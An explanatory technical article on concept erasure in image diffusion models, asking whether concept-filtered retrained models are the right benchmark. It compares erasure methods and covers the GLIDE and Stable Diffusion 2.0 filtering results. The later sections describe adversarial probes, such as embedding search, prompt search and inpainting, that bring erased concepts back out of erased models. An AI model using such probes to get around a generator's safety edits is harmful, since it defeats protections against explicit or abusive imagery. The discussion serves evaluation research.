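# Models trained without a concept as the standard for judging concept erasure in image generators

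## What a concept-filtered model is and why it is proposed as a yardstick

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description. Developers train it on a very large collection of captioned images, mostly from the web. Such collections include things that some people don't want the model to reproduce, such as nudity, a living painter's style, or a copyrighted cartoon character. Concept erasure means altering a trained model so that it stops producing one of these things but still produces everything else. A "concept" here is any property that an image can depict and whose presence can be determined by a yes-or-no rule.

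Judging whether an erasure has worked requires a model to compare the altered one with. The natural candidate is a concept-filtered model, or filtered model for short, whose builders removed the images showing the concept from the data before training. The same model trained on all the data is the full model, and a full model edited afterwards to remove the concept is an erased model. The idea that an erased model should resemble a filtered one comes from a related field, the deletion of personal records from trained models, and it fits concepts less well than records.

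### Training and prompting a diffusion model

Much of the work on erasure uses Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators whose weights anyone can download. It has three parts. An autoencoder compresses an image into a small array of numbers, called a latent, and expands a latent back into an image. A text encoder turns a prompt into a list of vectors. A denoising network, in most versions a U-Net, generates the latent for a new image.

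Training the denoising network is repetitive. The training program takes a captioned image, compresses it to a latent $z$, picks a noise level $t$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ according to that level. The network receives the noisy latent $z_t$, the level and the encoded caption $y$, and outputs a guess at the noise. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to shrink the average error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, y, t)\|^2 .$$

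To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. The prompt enters at every step through layers called cross-attention, where each region of the emerging image draws on the prompt vectors most relevant to it. Most systems also exaggerate the prompt's influence. At each step they run the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and push the result past the prompted prediction:

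$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, y, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)], \quad s > 1 .$$

This is called classifier-free guidance. The term in brackets is the direction in which the prompt shifts the image, and erasure methods use it directly.

Because training all three parts of an image generator is expensive, the standard approach is to train only the U-Net from scratch and use frozen, pretrained weights for the text encoder and autoencoder (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*). Filtering the generator's training data therefore affects only the U-Net. The text encoder is often CLIP, which was trained on a separate, large set of captioned images. That training data probably included the word for the filtered concept, and the encoder represents that word similarly to related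 ones.

A diffusion model cannot return "unknown". The text encoder converts any prompt into vectors, and the U-Net generates an image from them. Given the prompt "a church", a model trained without any pictures of churches will still produce an image, perhaps of a building, a street or a blur. Every erasure method has to settle what should appear in place of the missing concept, and the filtered model's output is one way to settle it.

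### What erasure changes

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, settle it with arithmetic. They want the edited model to give each image $x$ a probability

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}},$$

that is, its probability under the original model $\theta^*$, marked down according to how likely the image is to count as the concept $c$, with $\eta$ setting how harsh the markdown is. To turn this into noise predictions, write $d_c$ for the direction in which the prompt $c$ pulls the original model's picture, which is the bracket of the guidance formula:

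$$d_c = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) .$$

Whenever the prompt is $c$, fine-tuning trains the U-Net to predict

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\, d_c .$$

This is the guidance formula with the sign flipped. The original model provides the direction "towards Van Gogh", and fine-tuning trains the copy to move in the opposite direction. The method needs only the concept's name, not images, and takes 1,000 weight updates, each on a single sample. The choice of weights to update depends on what is being erased. Changing only the cross-attention layers removes a painter's style when the prompt names him and leaves other styles mostly intact. To remove a concept such as nudity whether or not the prompt mentions it, the method updates the remaining layers instead.

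In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) have the user choose a broader "anchor" concept to replace each target concept, such as cat for Grumpy Cat or painting for Van Gogh. They then fine-tune the model to match its images for the target prompt to those for the anchor prompt, which takes about five minutes per concept. In *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026) treat erasure as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the model stays as close as possible to the pretrained one while keeping a required distance from the unwanted distribution.

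All three objectives start from the full model and measure damage against it. None of them refers to a model that never saw the concept or makes the edited model resemble one, so whether it does is an empirical question. There are two accounts of what the edit does inside the weights: it steers the model away from a concept it can still produce (avoidance), or it removes the ability to produce the concept (destruction).

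### Filtering, defined

The definition of filtering is short. For Creţu and colleagues, a concept $c$ consists of a binary property, for instance "is a person less than 18 years old", and a function $L_c$ that returns True for an image depicting an object with that property and False for any other image. Given a dataset $D$ of images $x$ with captions $k$, the images that the rule marks form the subset

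$$D_c = \{(x, k) \in D : L_c(x) = \text{True}\},$$

and filtering means training on $D \setminus D_c$, the dataset with that subset taken out.

The function is an ideal. In practice a labeller stands in for it, either a person or a classifier, and the model trains on whatever the labeller let through. Before any labelling starts, somebody has to write the rule down, and the wording already settles a good deal. The study concerns a proposal from child-safety organisations to keep generators from making sexual images of minors by removing children from the training data. Its definition of "child" therefore takes in paintings, digital art and pictures showing only part of a body, since a model might otherwise assemble a child from such remnants. (Producing a combination never seen in training from parts that were seen goes by the name of composition.)

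A filtered model is most useful when it differs from the full model only in the missing images. Otherwise, a difference between the two models could come from a new text encoder or a longer training run as easily as from the filter. A filtered model that shares its full counterpart's architecture, data source and training recipe is a matched reference. Creţu and colleagues train their pairs with the same algorithm, settings, initial U-Net weights, data order and random noise.

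### The retraining standard

The idea that a model trained without the data is the right benchmark comes from machine unlearning, a field that developed around privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. If a hospital has already trained a model on a patient's record, deleting the record from the database doesn't change the model.

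*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines the requirement formally. Let $D$ be the training data without user $u$'s record, and $D' = D \cup d_u$ the data with it. Because training involves chance, training on $D'$ and then unlearning $d_u$ would give a distribution of models if repeated many times, and so would training on $D$ alone. The unlearning procedure succeeds when the two distributions are identical.

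They compare distributions because training draws random batches in a random order. Two runs on the same data end with different weights, and two runs on different data could in principle end with the same ones, so you cannot tell from a single model's weights whether a given record was used to train it. Retraining from scratch without the record guarantees that the new model carries none of its influence, which Bourtoule and colleagues call a certificate for the data's owner. To make retraining faster, they split the data into shards and train a separate model on each, so deleting a record requires retraining only one model. This was 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than full retraining on two simple tasks, and 1.36 times faster on ImageNet classification, with a loss of accuracy that transfer learning could reduce. The data must be split before the first training run, so the scheme cannot be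 used on a generator already trained as a single model.

Later work loosens the requirement from "identical" to "close" and often compares the models' behaviour instead of their weights. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) still defines exact unlearning as having parameters indistinguishable from those of a model trained from scratch on the retained data. For image generators, *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) sets the standard as a model that "behaves as if it was trained on" the dataset without the part to forget. Behaviour is easier to test because one can compare pictures. It is also a weaker standard, because two models can draw the same pictures for every prompt a tester tries and still differ on the next one, or in how fast they learn something new.

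### Records come with a list, concepts do not

In the hospital's case, the deletion request specifies exactly which row, $d_u$, to drop, so the retrained model is well defined apart from training noise. But for a concept, somebody has to find $D_c$. Gandikota and colleagues give this as the reason their problem differs from unlearning, since a model may have learned nudity or a painter's style from "a large and unknown subset" of its data.

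Better search would not fully solve this, because there is no settled rule for which images belong to a concept. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with Spiderman in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Removing every in-copyright image of the character that can be identified would leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween, and a model may learn the character well enough from those. Also removing comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the humanoid form would probably work, but it would ruin the model for nearly everything else. One has to choose a rule between these extremes, and each rule gives a different retrained model. A concept therefore has a family of never-trained benchmarks, one for each $L_c$, whereas a single record has only one. A paper that reports how close its erased model came to "the" filtered model has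 picked one of these benchmarks, perhaps without justifying the choice.

A model can be perfectly filtered under a narrow rule and still draw the concept. CommonCanvas is a text-to-image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, so it meets the rule "no unlicensed in-copyright images of Mickey Mouse". But its data include people's holiday photographs from places like Disney World, and it draws a recognisable mouse when given the prompt "Mickey Mouse". This happens because the rule excludes pictures by their legal status, while the concept a user has in mind is how the character looks.

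There is a second mismatch between the privacy standard and concept erasure, which a better rule would not remove. The privacy standard requires that the record had no effect on the model, while concept erasure requires that the model not draw the concept. Bogen and colleagues call the first aim removal and the second suppression, and argue that achieving one does not guarantee the other. Retraining without a certain phone number removes it completely, but a model that has learned what phone numbers look like may still generate it. Retraining without her record satisfies the patient, because nobody used her data. A company that has promised its users no nude images cares only about suppression, and having trained on none will not help it if the model still generates them.

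### The "gold standard", and why anyone erases instead

Bogen and colleagues report that the unlearning literature often calls retraining from scratch the "gold standard". They deliberately keep the quotation marks because retraining acts only on what somebody can identify in the training data, and it guarantees nothing about what the model generalises to from the rest. Creţu and colleagues cite that paper without these reservations when they write that training data filtering has been called the gold standard approach for disabling unwanted capabilities. This is a much stronger claim because it concerns what a model can do, not just whose data it used. They test this claim and find that filtering falls short of it.

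A concept-filtered model is still a reasonable standard because, if its training data was labelled well, its U-Net never learned the concept and can't contain a hidden trace of it. An erased model did learn the concept, and whether erasure removed it completely is always open to doubt.

Retraining on filtered data is also slow and expensive. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers trained on data filtered for explicit images, took 150,000 GPU-hours, according to Gandikota and colleagues. By comparison, 1,000 fine-tuning updates take very little compute. The difference grows with the number of removal requests. Kumari and colleagues hold that any creator should be able to opt out of a model at any time, but retraining for each request would be impractical. A developer may also learn only after release that a concept is a problem, and filtering it out then means training again from scratch.

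Labelling the images is also difficult. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children in captioned images, including keyword lists, face-based age estimators and models that answer questions about a picture. The best combination, which used both image and caption, found 93.9% of the child images in a benchmark of about 10,000. Applied to the full source dataset of 2.3 million images, it would miss at least 9,800 images of children. It also flagged 35% of the images without children, so filtering removed more than a quarter of the dataset. For a larger collection of 34 million images, the most sensitive method would have taken an estimated 11,920 days and \$23,400. They used a cheaper one that caught 87.3%, which leaves roughly 519,000 images of children in the filtered data.

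These numbers come from one concept with a deliberately broad definition, and a distinctive object such as a garbage truck should be easier to filter out. But they matter when interpreting any filtered model trained on web images. Unless somebody checked the labels by hand or the dataset came with reliable classes, a model described as trained without a concept was trained on far fewer examples of it, not zero.

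*ActErase* (2026), which proposes a way to erase concepts without any training, rejects filtering for much the same reasons, citing the cost and the risk that the concept will get in anyway through seemingly safe prompts and force another round of retraining. Erasure is thus a cheaper substitute for filtering, which makes it tempting to judge an erased model against a filtered one.

### Four things to measure

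"As good as a filtered model" can mean at least four things: the same output under plain prompts, the same output under probes, the same amount of training needed to relearn the concept, or the same quality on everything else. An erased model could match a filtered one on one of these but not another, and experiments comparing the two seldom measure all four.

**Output under plain prompts.** This test asks the model for the concept and counts how many pictures show it. *Pristine Models* (Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses both prompts that name the concept and prompts that only describe it ("a small red beetle with black spots" for a ladybird), and its reference for safety is a model trained only on safe data. That reference rarely scores exactly zero, because the labeller used to filter its training data missed some images, the remaining images supply parts of the concept, and the classifier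 that judges the output makes mistakes. The rate at which a judge still finds the concept in the filtered model's pictures is the floor. An erased model can score below the floor, and whether that is good depends on which of the two aims described above applies. For a company that wants as few offending pictures as possible, lower is better. By the retraining standard, a model that draws the concept less often than the filtered model does has also missed the target, probably because the edit actively pushes it away from the concept.

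A probe tests whether a model has knowledge of a concept that ordinary prompts do not reveal. For example, it might search automatically for an odd string of words, or a particular starting noise, that makes an erased model produce the concept again. A successful probe is hard to interpret alone, because a strong enough search might extract a fair likeness even from a model that was never trained on the concept, by steering the U-Net through shapes and textures it learned elsewhere. The filtered model therefore serves as a control. If the same probe with the same search budget succeeds equally often on both models, its success is no evidence that the erased model kept anything.

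**Relearning effort** is the number of images or training steps that a model needs in fine-tuning before it produces the concept. It is never very high. Creţu and colleagues note that 3 to 10 pictures are enough to teach an existing generator a specific new subject in less than an hour on a small GPU, and a filtered generator that already draws everything else also learns quickly. The useful measurement is therefore the gap between the filtered and erased models. If the filtered model needs 500 steps to learn to draw a church and the erased model needs 50, the erased model had kept some knowledge of churches. This may be the most important comparison for weights that anyone can download, since anyone can then fine-tune them.

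A filtered model is a doubtful ideal for judging the quality of images unrelated to the erased concept. A photograph of a rifle on sand also shows sand, a shadow and a camera angle, and a model trained without it loses what it would have taught about those too. Kumari and colleagues therefore compare their edited models with the full model on neighbouring concepts, such as other breeds of cat when they ablate Grumpy Cat. Khalafi and colleagues likewise measure losses relative to the pretrained model in their optimisation. Under a literal retraining standard, an erased model would fail if it still benefited from what the removed photographs taught it about shadows, because it would differ from a model that never saw them. Hardly anyone wants to apply the standard that strictly, except where the complaint is about the use of the data itself. Rajan and colleagues define the full model as the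 reference for quality and the safe-only model as the reference for safety, and aim for a model that matches each on its own measure. A filtered model fails that criterion because it does not match the full model's quality.

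## Early comparisons: retrained CIFAR-10 models, GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 2.0

Retraining a generator without a concept is practical when the images are tiny. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained a diffusion model on it from scratch without one class and reported the results in the same table as two erased models. At full scale, early comparisons had to rely on OpenAI's GLIDE (2021) and Stable Diffusion 2.0 (2022), which their developers had trained on filtered data for their own safety reasons.

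### A retrained row in the table

The CIFAR-10 generator takes a class label where Stable Diffusion takes a sentence, so it has no text encoder. For the reference, Fan and colleagues dropped a class from the data (airplane, in their main example) and trained a new model for 80,000 steps. SalUn, their own erasure method, needs 1,000 steps at the same batch size. It measures how strongly each weight affects the model's error on the airplane images and freezes the half that matters least. It then fine-tunes the other half to minimise

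$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c') - \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c)\|^2 + \beta\,\ell(\theta; D_r),$$

where $c$ is the forgotten class, $c'$ a different class, and $\ell(\theta; D_r)$ the ordinary training error on the remaining data. The first term teaches the model to treat a request for an airplane like a request for, say, a truck. The second preserves its ability to draw everything else.

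Forgetting accuracy is the share of pictures generated under the forgotten label that a separate classifier assigns to some other class. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures quality on the remaining classes by comparing the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower is better. The third model in the table is ESD, the reversed-guidance method of Gandikota and colleagues.

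| Model | Forgetting accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 100 | 11.69 |
| SalUn | 100 | 11.21 |
| ESD | 100 | 17.37 |

All three models score 100, so the floor is zero and this measure can't rank the two erasure methods. (Fan and colleagues also write that SalUn falls 0.84% short of ESD here, but their table does not show this gap.) A floor of zero is expected in this setting because a class label is only an index, and once the airplane images are gone nothing connects it to airplanes. A text encoder trained elsewhere supplies that connection, so the result may not carry over to text-to-image models.

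The methods do differ in FID. SalUn's score is 0.48 below the retrained model's, and ESD's is 5.68 above it. The table gives no spread across training runs, so the gap between SalUn and the retrained model could be noise, but ESD clearly damaged the other classes.

The retrained model's images are more informative than its scores. Given the airplane label, it generates clean images of something else. These images are a useful benchmark because the classifier also counts noise as "not an airplane". When Fan and colleagues let SalUn change a random half of the weights, it sometimes produced noise under the forgotten label. They call this over-forgetting because the retrained model does not do it. They also suspect that ESD's perfect score is partly due to poor image quality.

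The same study applies the retraining standard more strictly in its experiments on image classifiers, where the task is to forget a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images. A classifier retrained without those images still labels 94.76% of them correctly, because they look much like the images it kept. Fan and colleagues therefore rank unlearning methods by how close they come to the retrained classifier, so a method that got every forgotten image wrong would rank badly. For the generators, they instead count higher forgetting accuracy and lower FID as better, whatever the retrained model scores.

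For Stable Diffusion, Fan and colleagues erased classes from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet categories, but left out retraining because of its cost. They could therefore only compare erasure methods with one another, and such results vary a great deal between papers. Gandikota and colleagues found that after erasure with their method, ESD, a classifier still recognised the erased class in an average of 12.6% of pictures, and in 54.2% for churches. Fan and colleagues tested ESD on the same ten classes, with the same type of classifier and almost the same prompt, and their figures work out at 0.6% on average and 1.4% for churches. Neither group had a model trained without the erased class, so nobody could say which rates were closer to what such a model would produce.

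### GLIDE without people

Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) built GLIDE, a text-to-image diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters, and judged that it would make convincing deepfakes much easier to produce. OpenAI instead released a version with 300 million parameters, trained on data from which it had removed images of people, violent images and some hate symbols.

To build the people filter, Nichol and colleagues hand-labelled several thousand random images, ran three crops of each through CLIP to get features, and trained a simple classifier on those features. They then adjusted its decision threshold until it missed fewer than 1% of the images with people. An earlier version had missed people who were poorly lit or partly hidden, and using a CLIP model with smaller image patches fixed the known cases. When they ran the filter on 1,024 new images and inspected those it passed, they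 found no people.

Finding no people among roughly a thousand images does not rule out a true rate of about 0.3%. The source collection ran to several hundred million images, so a rate like that could leave hundreds of thousands of pictures of people in the training data. The real number may be far lower, but the sample was too small to tell.

Nichol and colleagues then used adversarial prompts to try to make the filtered model draw people, but never got a recognisable human. Filtering Stable Diffusion in the same way would probably give a weaker result, because GLIDE's text encoder, unlike Stable Diffusion's, is trained with the rest of the model on the filtered captions.

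They had more success when they added a second model. In CLIP guidance, a copy of CLIP scores how well the half-finished picture fits the prompt, and each denoising step shifts the picture in the direction that raises the score:

$$\hat\mu_\theta(x_t \mid c) = \mu_\theta(x_t \mid c) + s\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t \mid c)\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\big).$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ and $\Sigma_\theta$ are the generator's mean and variance for the next step, $f$ and $g$ are CLIP's image and caption encoders, and $s$ sets the strength of the guidance. The public CLIP model was trained on unfiltered images. When Nichol and colleagues used the filtered generator in a public CLIP-guided program, the two models together produced some recognisable facial expressions and some hateful imagery.

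The GLIDE paper also reports a control, which many later probing studies lack. When the same CLIP model guided a public ImageNet generator, the pictures were of roughly the same quality and often more recognisable. The filtered release therefore added little to what anyone could already do, which was what mattered in deciding whether to release it. The control doesn't show that all the knowledge of faces came from CLIP, because many ImageNet photographs include people, so the control generator was also trained on images of people.

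To find out what the filtered model had lost, Nichol and colleagues trained another 300-million-parameter model on their full dataset with the same hyperparameters. The full model was much better at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. It also drew orange triangles and recycling symbols more faithfully, although nobody had filtered those out. They attributed the difference in symbols to the filtered model's smaller dataset. Another possible explanation is the data source, since the full model learned from the images used for DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier generator, and the filtered model learned from a new collection that barely overlapped with them. Because the two models differ in data source, dataset size and filter, comparing them can't show how much of the loss came from removing people.

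The filtered model produced more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys", so it had learned an association about people without pictures of them. It could also still fill in a masked region of an image the user supplied.

Creţu and colleagues read the GLIDE result as a sign that removing every person from the training data is enough to stop misuse by prompting alone, but they consider the resulting model far less general than any commercial or open one. In their own study, they also fine-tune the filtered model on images of the missing concept, which the GLIDE tests did not include.

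### Stable Diffusion 2.0 as a competitor

LAION-5B, the web dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, includes a score for each image that estimates how likely it is to be unsafe for work. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 trained it without the high-scoring images. Gandikota and colleagues therefore used it as the filtered model to compare with ESD, which they had applied to version 1.4.

They used the Inappropriate Image Prompts benchmark (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce offensive pictures even though many of them mention nothing explicit. Each model generated one picture per prompt, and the nudity detector NudeNet checked the pictures for exposed body parts. The last column below is calculated from their counts. It gives the smallest number of prompts $n$ for which the chance of at least one flagged picture, $1-(1-r)^n$, reaches 95%, where $r$ is the flagged share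 and the prompts are treated as independent random draws from the benchmark.

| Model | Flagged images | Share of prompts | Prompts for a 95% chance of one flagged image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 796 | 16.9% | 17 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 (filtered) | 417 | 8.9% | 33 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 after ESD | 134 | 2.8% | 104 |

The count for the full model looks sound. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), three people labeled version 1.4's pictures for the same prompts and found nudity in 15.5%. But Gandikota and colleagues noticed that the detector raised many false alarms for male genitalia, so they checked that category by hand. They found that ESD had removed it completely, while version 2.0 had removed only 60%.

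Gandikota and colleagues treat version 2.0 as a competitor, and ESD easily beats it on these counts. That is a fair conclusion for a company that wants fewer nude pictures. But the 417 flagged images are what version 2.0 still produces after its training data was filtered, and we can't tell from the count how many of them result from explicit pictures that scored below the filter's cut-off and stayed in the data. The developers chose that cut-off, and they filtered less aggressively for version 2.1. Creţu and colleagues cite later studies confirming that the 2.x models still produce sexually explicit images. They add that the filtering was heuristic, with no formal account of what it should remove, which makes such failures hard to explain.

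Version 2.0 also differs from 1.4 in more than the filter. Its developers replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with a newly trained one, made a new selection of training images and trained a new U-Net from scratch. The two U-Nets therefore receive different vectors for the same I2P prompt, and some of the drop from 796 to 417 may come from the new encoder responding differently to suggestive wording or artists' names. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the expense of each training run makes it hard to tie a particular change in the data to a change in what the model can do. The same difficulty applies to users' complaints that the filter made pictures worse in general.

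Later benchmarks mostly stopped using the filtered model as a standard. Chen and colleagues compare 13 erasure methods, all applied to version 1.4, and score each by the share of the original model's unsafe images that it removes. They class version 2.1 as "dataset cleaning" and, citing cost, report it only in an appendix. Scoring against the original model alone is also inconclusive. One variant of ESD removed 83% of flagged images in Gandikota and colleagues' tests but 6.4% on the same prompts in this benchmark. Chen and colleagues had widened the target from nudity to include violence and horror, and had replaced NudeNet with a model that answers questions about pictures.

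### What a matched reference must hold fixed

Filtering has since become something that large companies promise. According to Creţu and colleagues, OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow child-safety recommendations that include removing children from datasets with adult content. A filtered release only works as a reference, however, if somebody also trains its unfiltered twin, and a developer with a safe model to ship has little reason to pay for that. Researchers who want the comparison have to build both models themselves and keep the following the same:

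- **The network.** Both models need the same architecture and size, and the same text encoder and autoencoder if those stay frozen.
- **The data source.** Both models must draw on one collection, which GLIDE's two did not.
- **The training run.** Settings, starting weights, data order and noise should all match. Where the budget allows, several runs per model show how much varies by chance.
- **The starting point for erasure.** The erased model has to be an edit of the full twin. ESD on version 1.4 against version 2.0 fails this condition.
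- **The test.** All models should get the same prompts, guidance strength, number of denoising steps and judge.

The filter's rule, labeller and threshold also need to be public, along with an estimate of how many images of the concept got through.

Dataset size is harder to hold fixed, because filtering always shrinks the data. If both models train for the same number of steps, the filtered one sees each remaining image more often, and if they make the same number of passes over their data, it trains for less time. The difference is negligible for a rare concept but large for a filter as broad as the one for children. One remedy is to train a third model after deleting the same number of images at random. If Nichol and colleagues had trained such a model from GLIDE's filtered collection, they could have used it to test their guess about why the orange triangles came out worse.

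## Probing erased models without a never-trained control

A matched reference requires training a large generator twice, so most researchers studying what an erased model still contains probe only that model. If the concept comes back, they usually conclude that the model had kept the knowledge. Hardly anyone checks whether the same probe would also produce the concept in a model that had never seen it.

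*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the broadest sets of probes. An image model draws something for any prompt, so an erased model that responds to "image of a dog" with a coherent picture of something else may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or may still have that ability but be steered away from using it.

### Avoidance and destruction

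Bayes' rule helps to separate the two possibilities. The probability that a model draws image $x$ for prompt $c$ depends on two factors:

$$P(x\mid c) \propto P(x)\,P(c\mid x).$$

$P(x)$ is how likely the model is to draw $x$ with no prompt, and $P(c\mid x)$ is how well $x$ fits the prompt. The bracketed term in classifier-free guidance is the direction that increases $P(c\mid x)$.

Lu and colleagues call an erasure guidance-based avoidance when the edit disturbs $P(c\mid x)$. Pictures of churches stay as likely as before, but the word "church" no longer guides the model to them. In destruction-based removal, the edit lowers $P(x)$ for pictures of churches and leaves the guidance intact, so the prompt still guides the model towards a church, but the model can no longer draw one. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Lu and colleagues define destruction as a fall in the concept's unconditional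 likelihood, whereas in the preprint they wrote only "likelihood".

A model that merely avoids churches should still draw one when given a better input than the word, such as an embedding optimized to produce a church or part of a picture of one, whereas a model that has lost the concept should fail even with these inputs. Losing the concept should also do more damage to related concepts such as castles and chapels, because pictures of them share a lot with pictures of churches.

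The replacements should also differ between the two cases. If the guidance still points toward a church but the model can no longer draw one, the model should draw the nearest thing it can, and much the same thing each time. If the edit has disturbed the guidance, the prompt gives little direction, and the pictures should vary much as they do when the model has no prompt.

A filtered model doesn't quite fit either account. It assigns church pictures a low $P(x)$, as a model does after destruction, but its U-Net also never learned how the word "church" should guide image generation, apart from what carries over from captions with related words. So even a model that passed every test for destruction might behave differently from one that never learned the concept.

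### Seven erasers, thirteen concepts

Lu and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They targeted ten objects, including a church, a golf ball, a spaniel breed and a freshwater fish called the tench, as well as the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They used an ImageNet classifier to check whether a picture showed the object, and a separate classifier to judge the styles.

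UCE calculates new cross-attention weights without training, and RECE repeats such an edit to block embeddings that would bring the concept back. ESD-x and ESD-u are the two variants of Gandikota and colleagues' reversed-guidance method, and ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the concept less likely. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts, then fine-tunes the model against them.

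The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the erased concept, in per cent, as reported in the preprint. Lower accuracy means more thorough erasure. The last column gives accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

| Model | Plain prompt | Embedding search | Prompt search | Added noise | Completion from step 10 | Inpainting | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 61.7 | 52.2 |
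| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 21.2 | 63.8 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 6.1 | 66.8 | 60.4 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 36.9 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 68.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 54.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 75.0 |
| Unedited model | – | – | – | – | 78.0 | 77.7 | – |

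All seven erasure methods look successful with plain prompts, but under the search for new embeddings their results range from 0.6% to 71.2%. Lu and colleagues interpret UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u as avoiding the concept, and gradient ascent as coming closest to destroying it. STEREO and the task-vector method resist searches for better text, but STEREO fails when the original model runs the first ten steps of generation, and the task-vector model can still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*. On the project page for the NeurIPS version, Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing erasure methods rely on avoidance.

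Lu and colleagues' separate test, dynamic concept tracing, supports the same grouping. They erased each concept at increasing strengths, generated 25 images per concept and measured how far the images were from the original model's in CLIP's feature space. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images moved away steadily and ended at a consistent substitute. With the ESD variants, they changed abruptly, then moved little as the edit got stronger, and the substitutes varied. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the test can mislead, since avoidance may also produce a consistent substitute.

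The embedding-search and unrelated-concepts columns rank the methods almost identically, so the "destroyed" models may fail to draw churches partly because they are worse at drawing anything. General damage can't be the whole explanation, because gradient ascent still gets unrelated concepts right 52.2% of the time and the erased one 0.6% of the time. But these results don't show how much of a low score comes from forgetting and how much from damage. A filtered model with normal image quality would help to separate the two.

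### What the embedding search brings in

The embedding-search column uses textual inversion, which keeps the model's weights frozen and optimises a new text embedding so that the model reproduces example pictures. Rinon Gal and colleagues introduced it in 2022 so that users could supply a few photographs of their own subject and generate images of it in new scenes. The technique is designed to make a model draw things that it has no name for and that were often absent from its training data.

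Searching for an embedding that reproduces example pictures of an erased concept is an awkward test of whether the model remembers it, because the pictures show the concept and the search compresses them into the embedding. If a model has never seen a church but can draw stone walls, tall windows and pointed roofs, some embedding may make it draw all of them in about the right arrangement. The search could then succeed even if the model never learned what a church looks like.

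The best evidence against this worry is in the same column. If embedding search could get any concept out of any model, it should have worked on gradient ascent, STEREO and the task-vector model, but it reached at most 6.3% there. So the probe does respond to some difference between the erasers. However, none of these models is a good substitute for one that never trained on the concept. Their edits push the weights away from the concept, which filtering the training data doesn't do. Embedding search could well produce a church more easily from a filtered model than from one trained to avoid churches.

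If a matched model trained without the concept scored 60% under the same search, UCE's 71.2% would be weak evidence that it retained anything, and ESD-u, at 31.8%, would be harder to lead to the concept than a model that never saw it. If the filtered model scored 5%, the usual reading that UCE, ESD-x and RECE retain the concept would be right. The table is compatible with both cases because it doesn't include a filtered model. It also lacks the unedited model's score under this search, so the erased models' scores can't be compared with either reference point.

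UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for adversarial prompts, raises the same question, though probably to a lesser degree, because words can encode less information about the target than a free vector can. It also scores much lower against the erasers that embedding search defeats, with 26.8% for UCE and 7.2% for RECE.

### Half a picture as a hint

In the inpainting probe, the model must fill in the masked center of a picture of the concept. Lu and colleagues reason that a model with no knowledge of the concept should not be able to do this correctly. All the erased models scored between 61.7% and 69.1%, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model.

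The erasers rank in roughly the same order as under the embedding search, but their scores span only 7.4 points, a far smaller range. Gradient ascent, which scores near zero almost everywhere else, reaches 61.7% here. The likely reason is that the classifier judges the whole image, including the part the model didn't draw. A photograph of a church with a hole in the middle may still show a spire, a churchyard and half a door, so the classifier may recognize the church whichever eraser was used.

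One could check this without a filtered model by painting the masked area flat grey, running the classifier on the result and subtracting that score. Lu and colleagues also report a second measure confined to the masked area, the CLIP similarity between the filled region and the concept's name, which runs from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE. But it is hard to say what counts as a low value. The areas the gradient-ascent model fills in score 24.8, and the pictures it draws for the plain prompt, almost none of which the classifier recognises, score 24.3.

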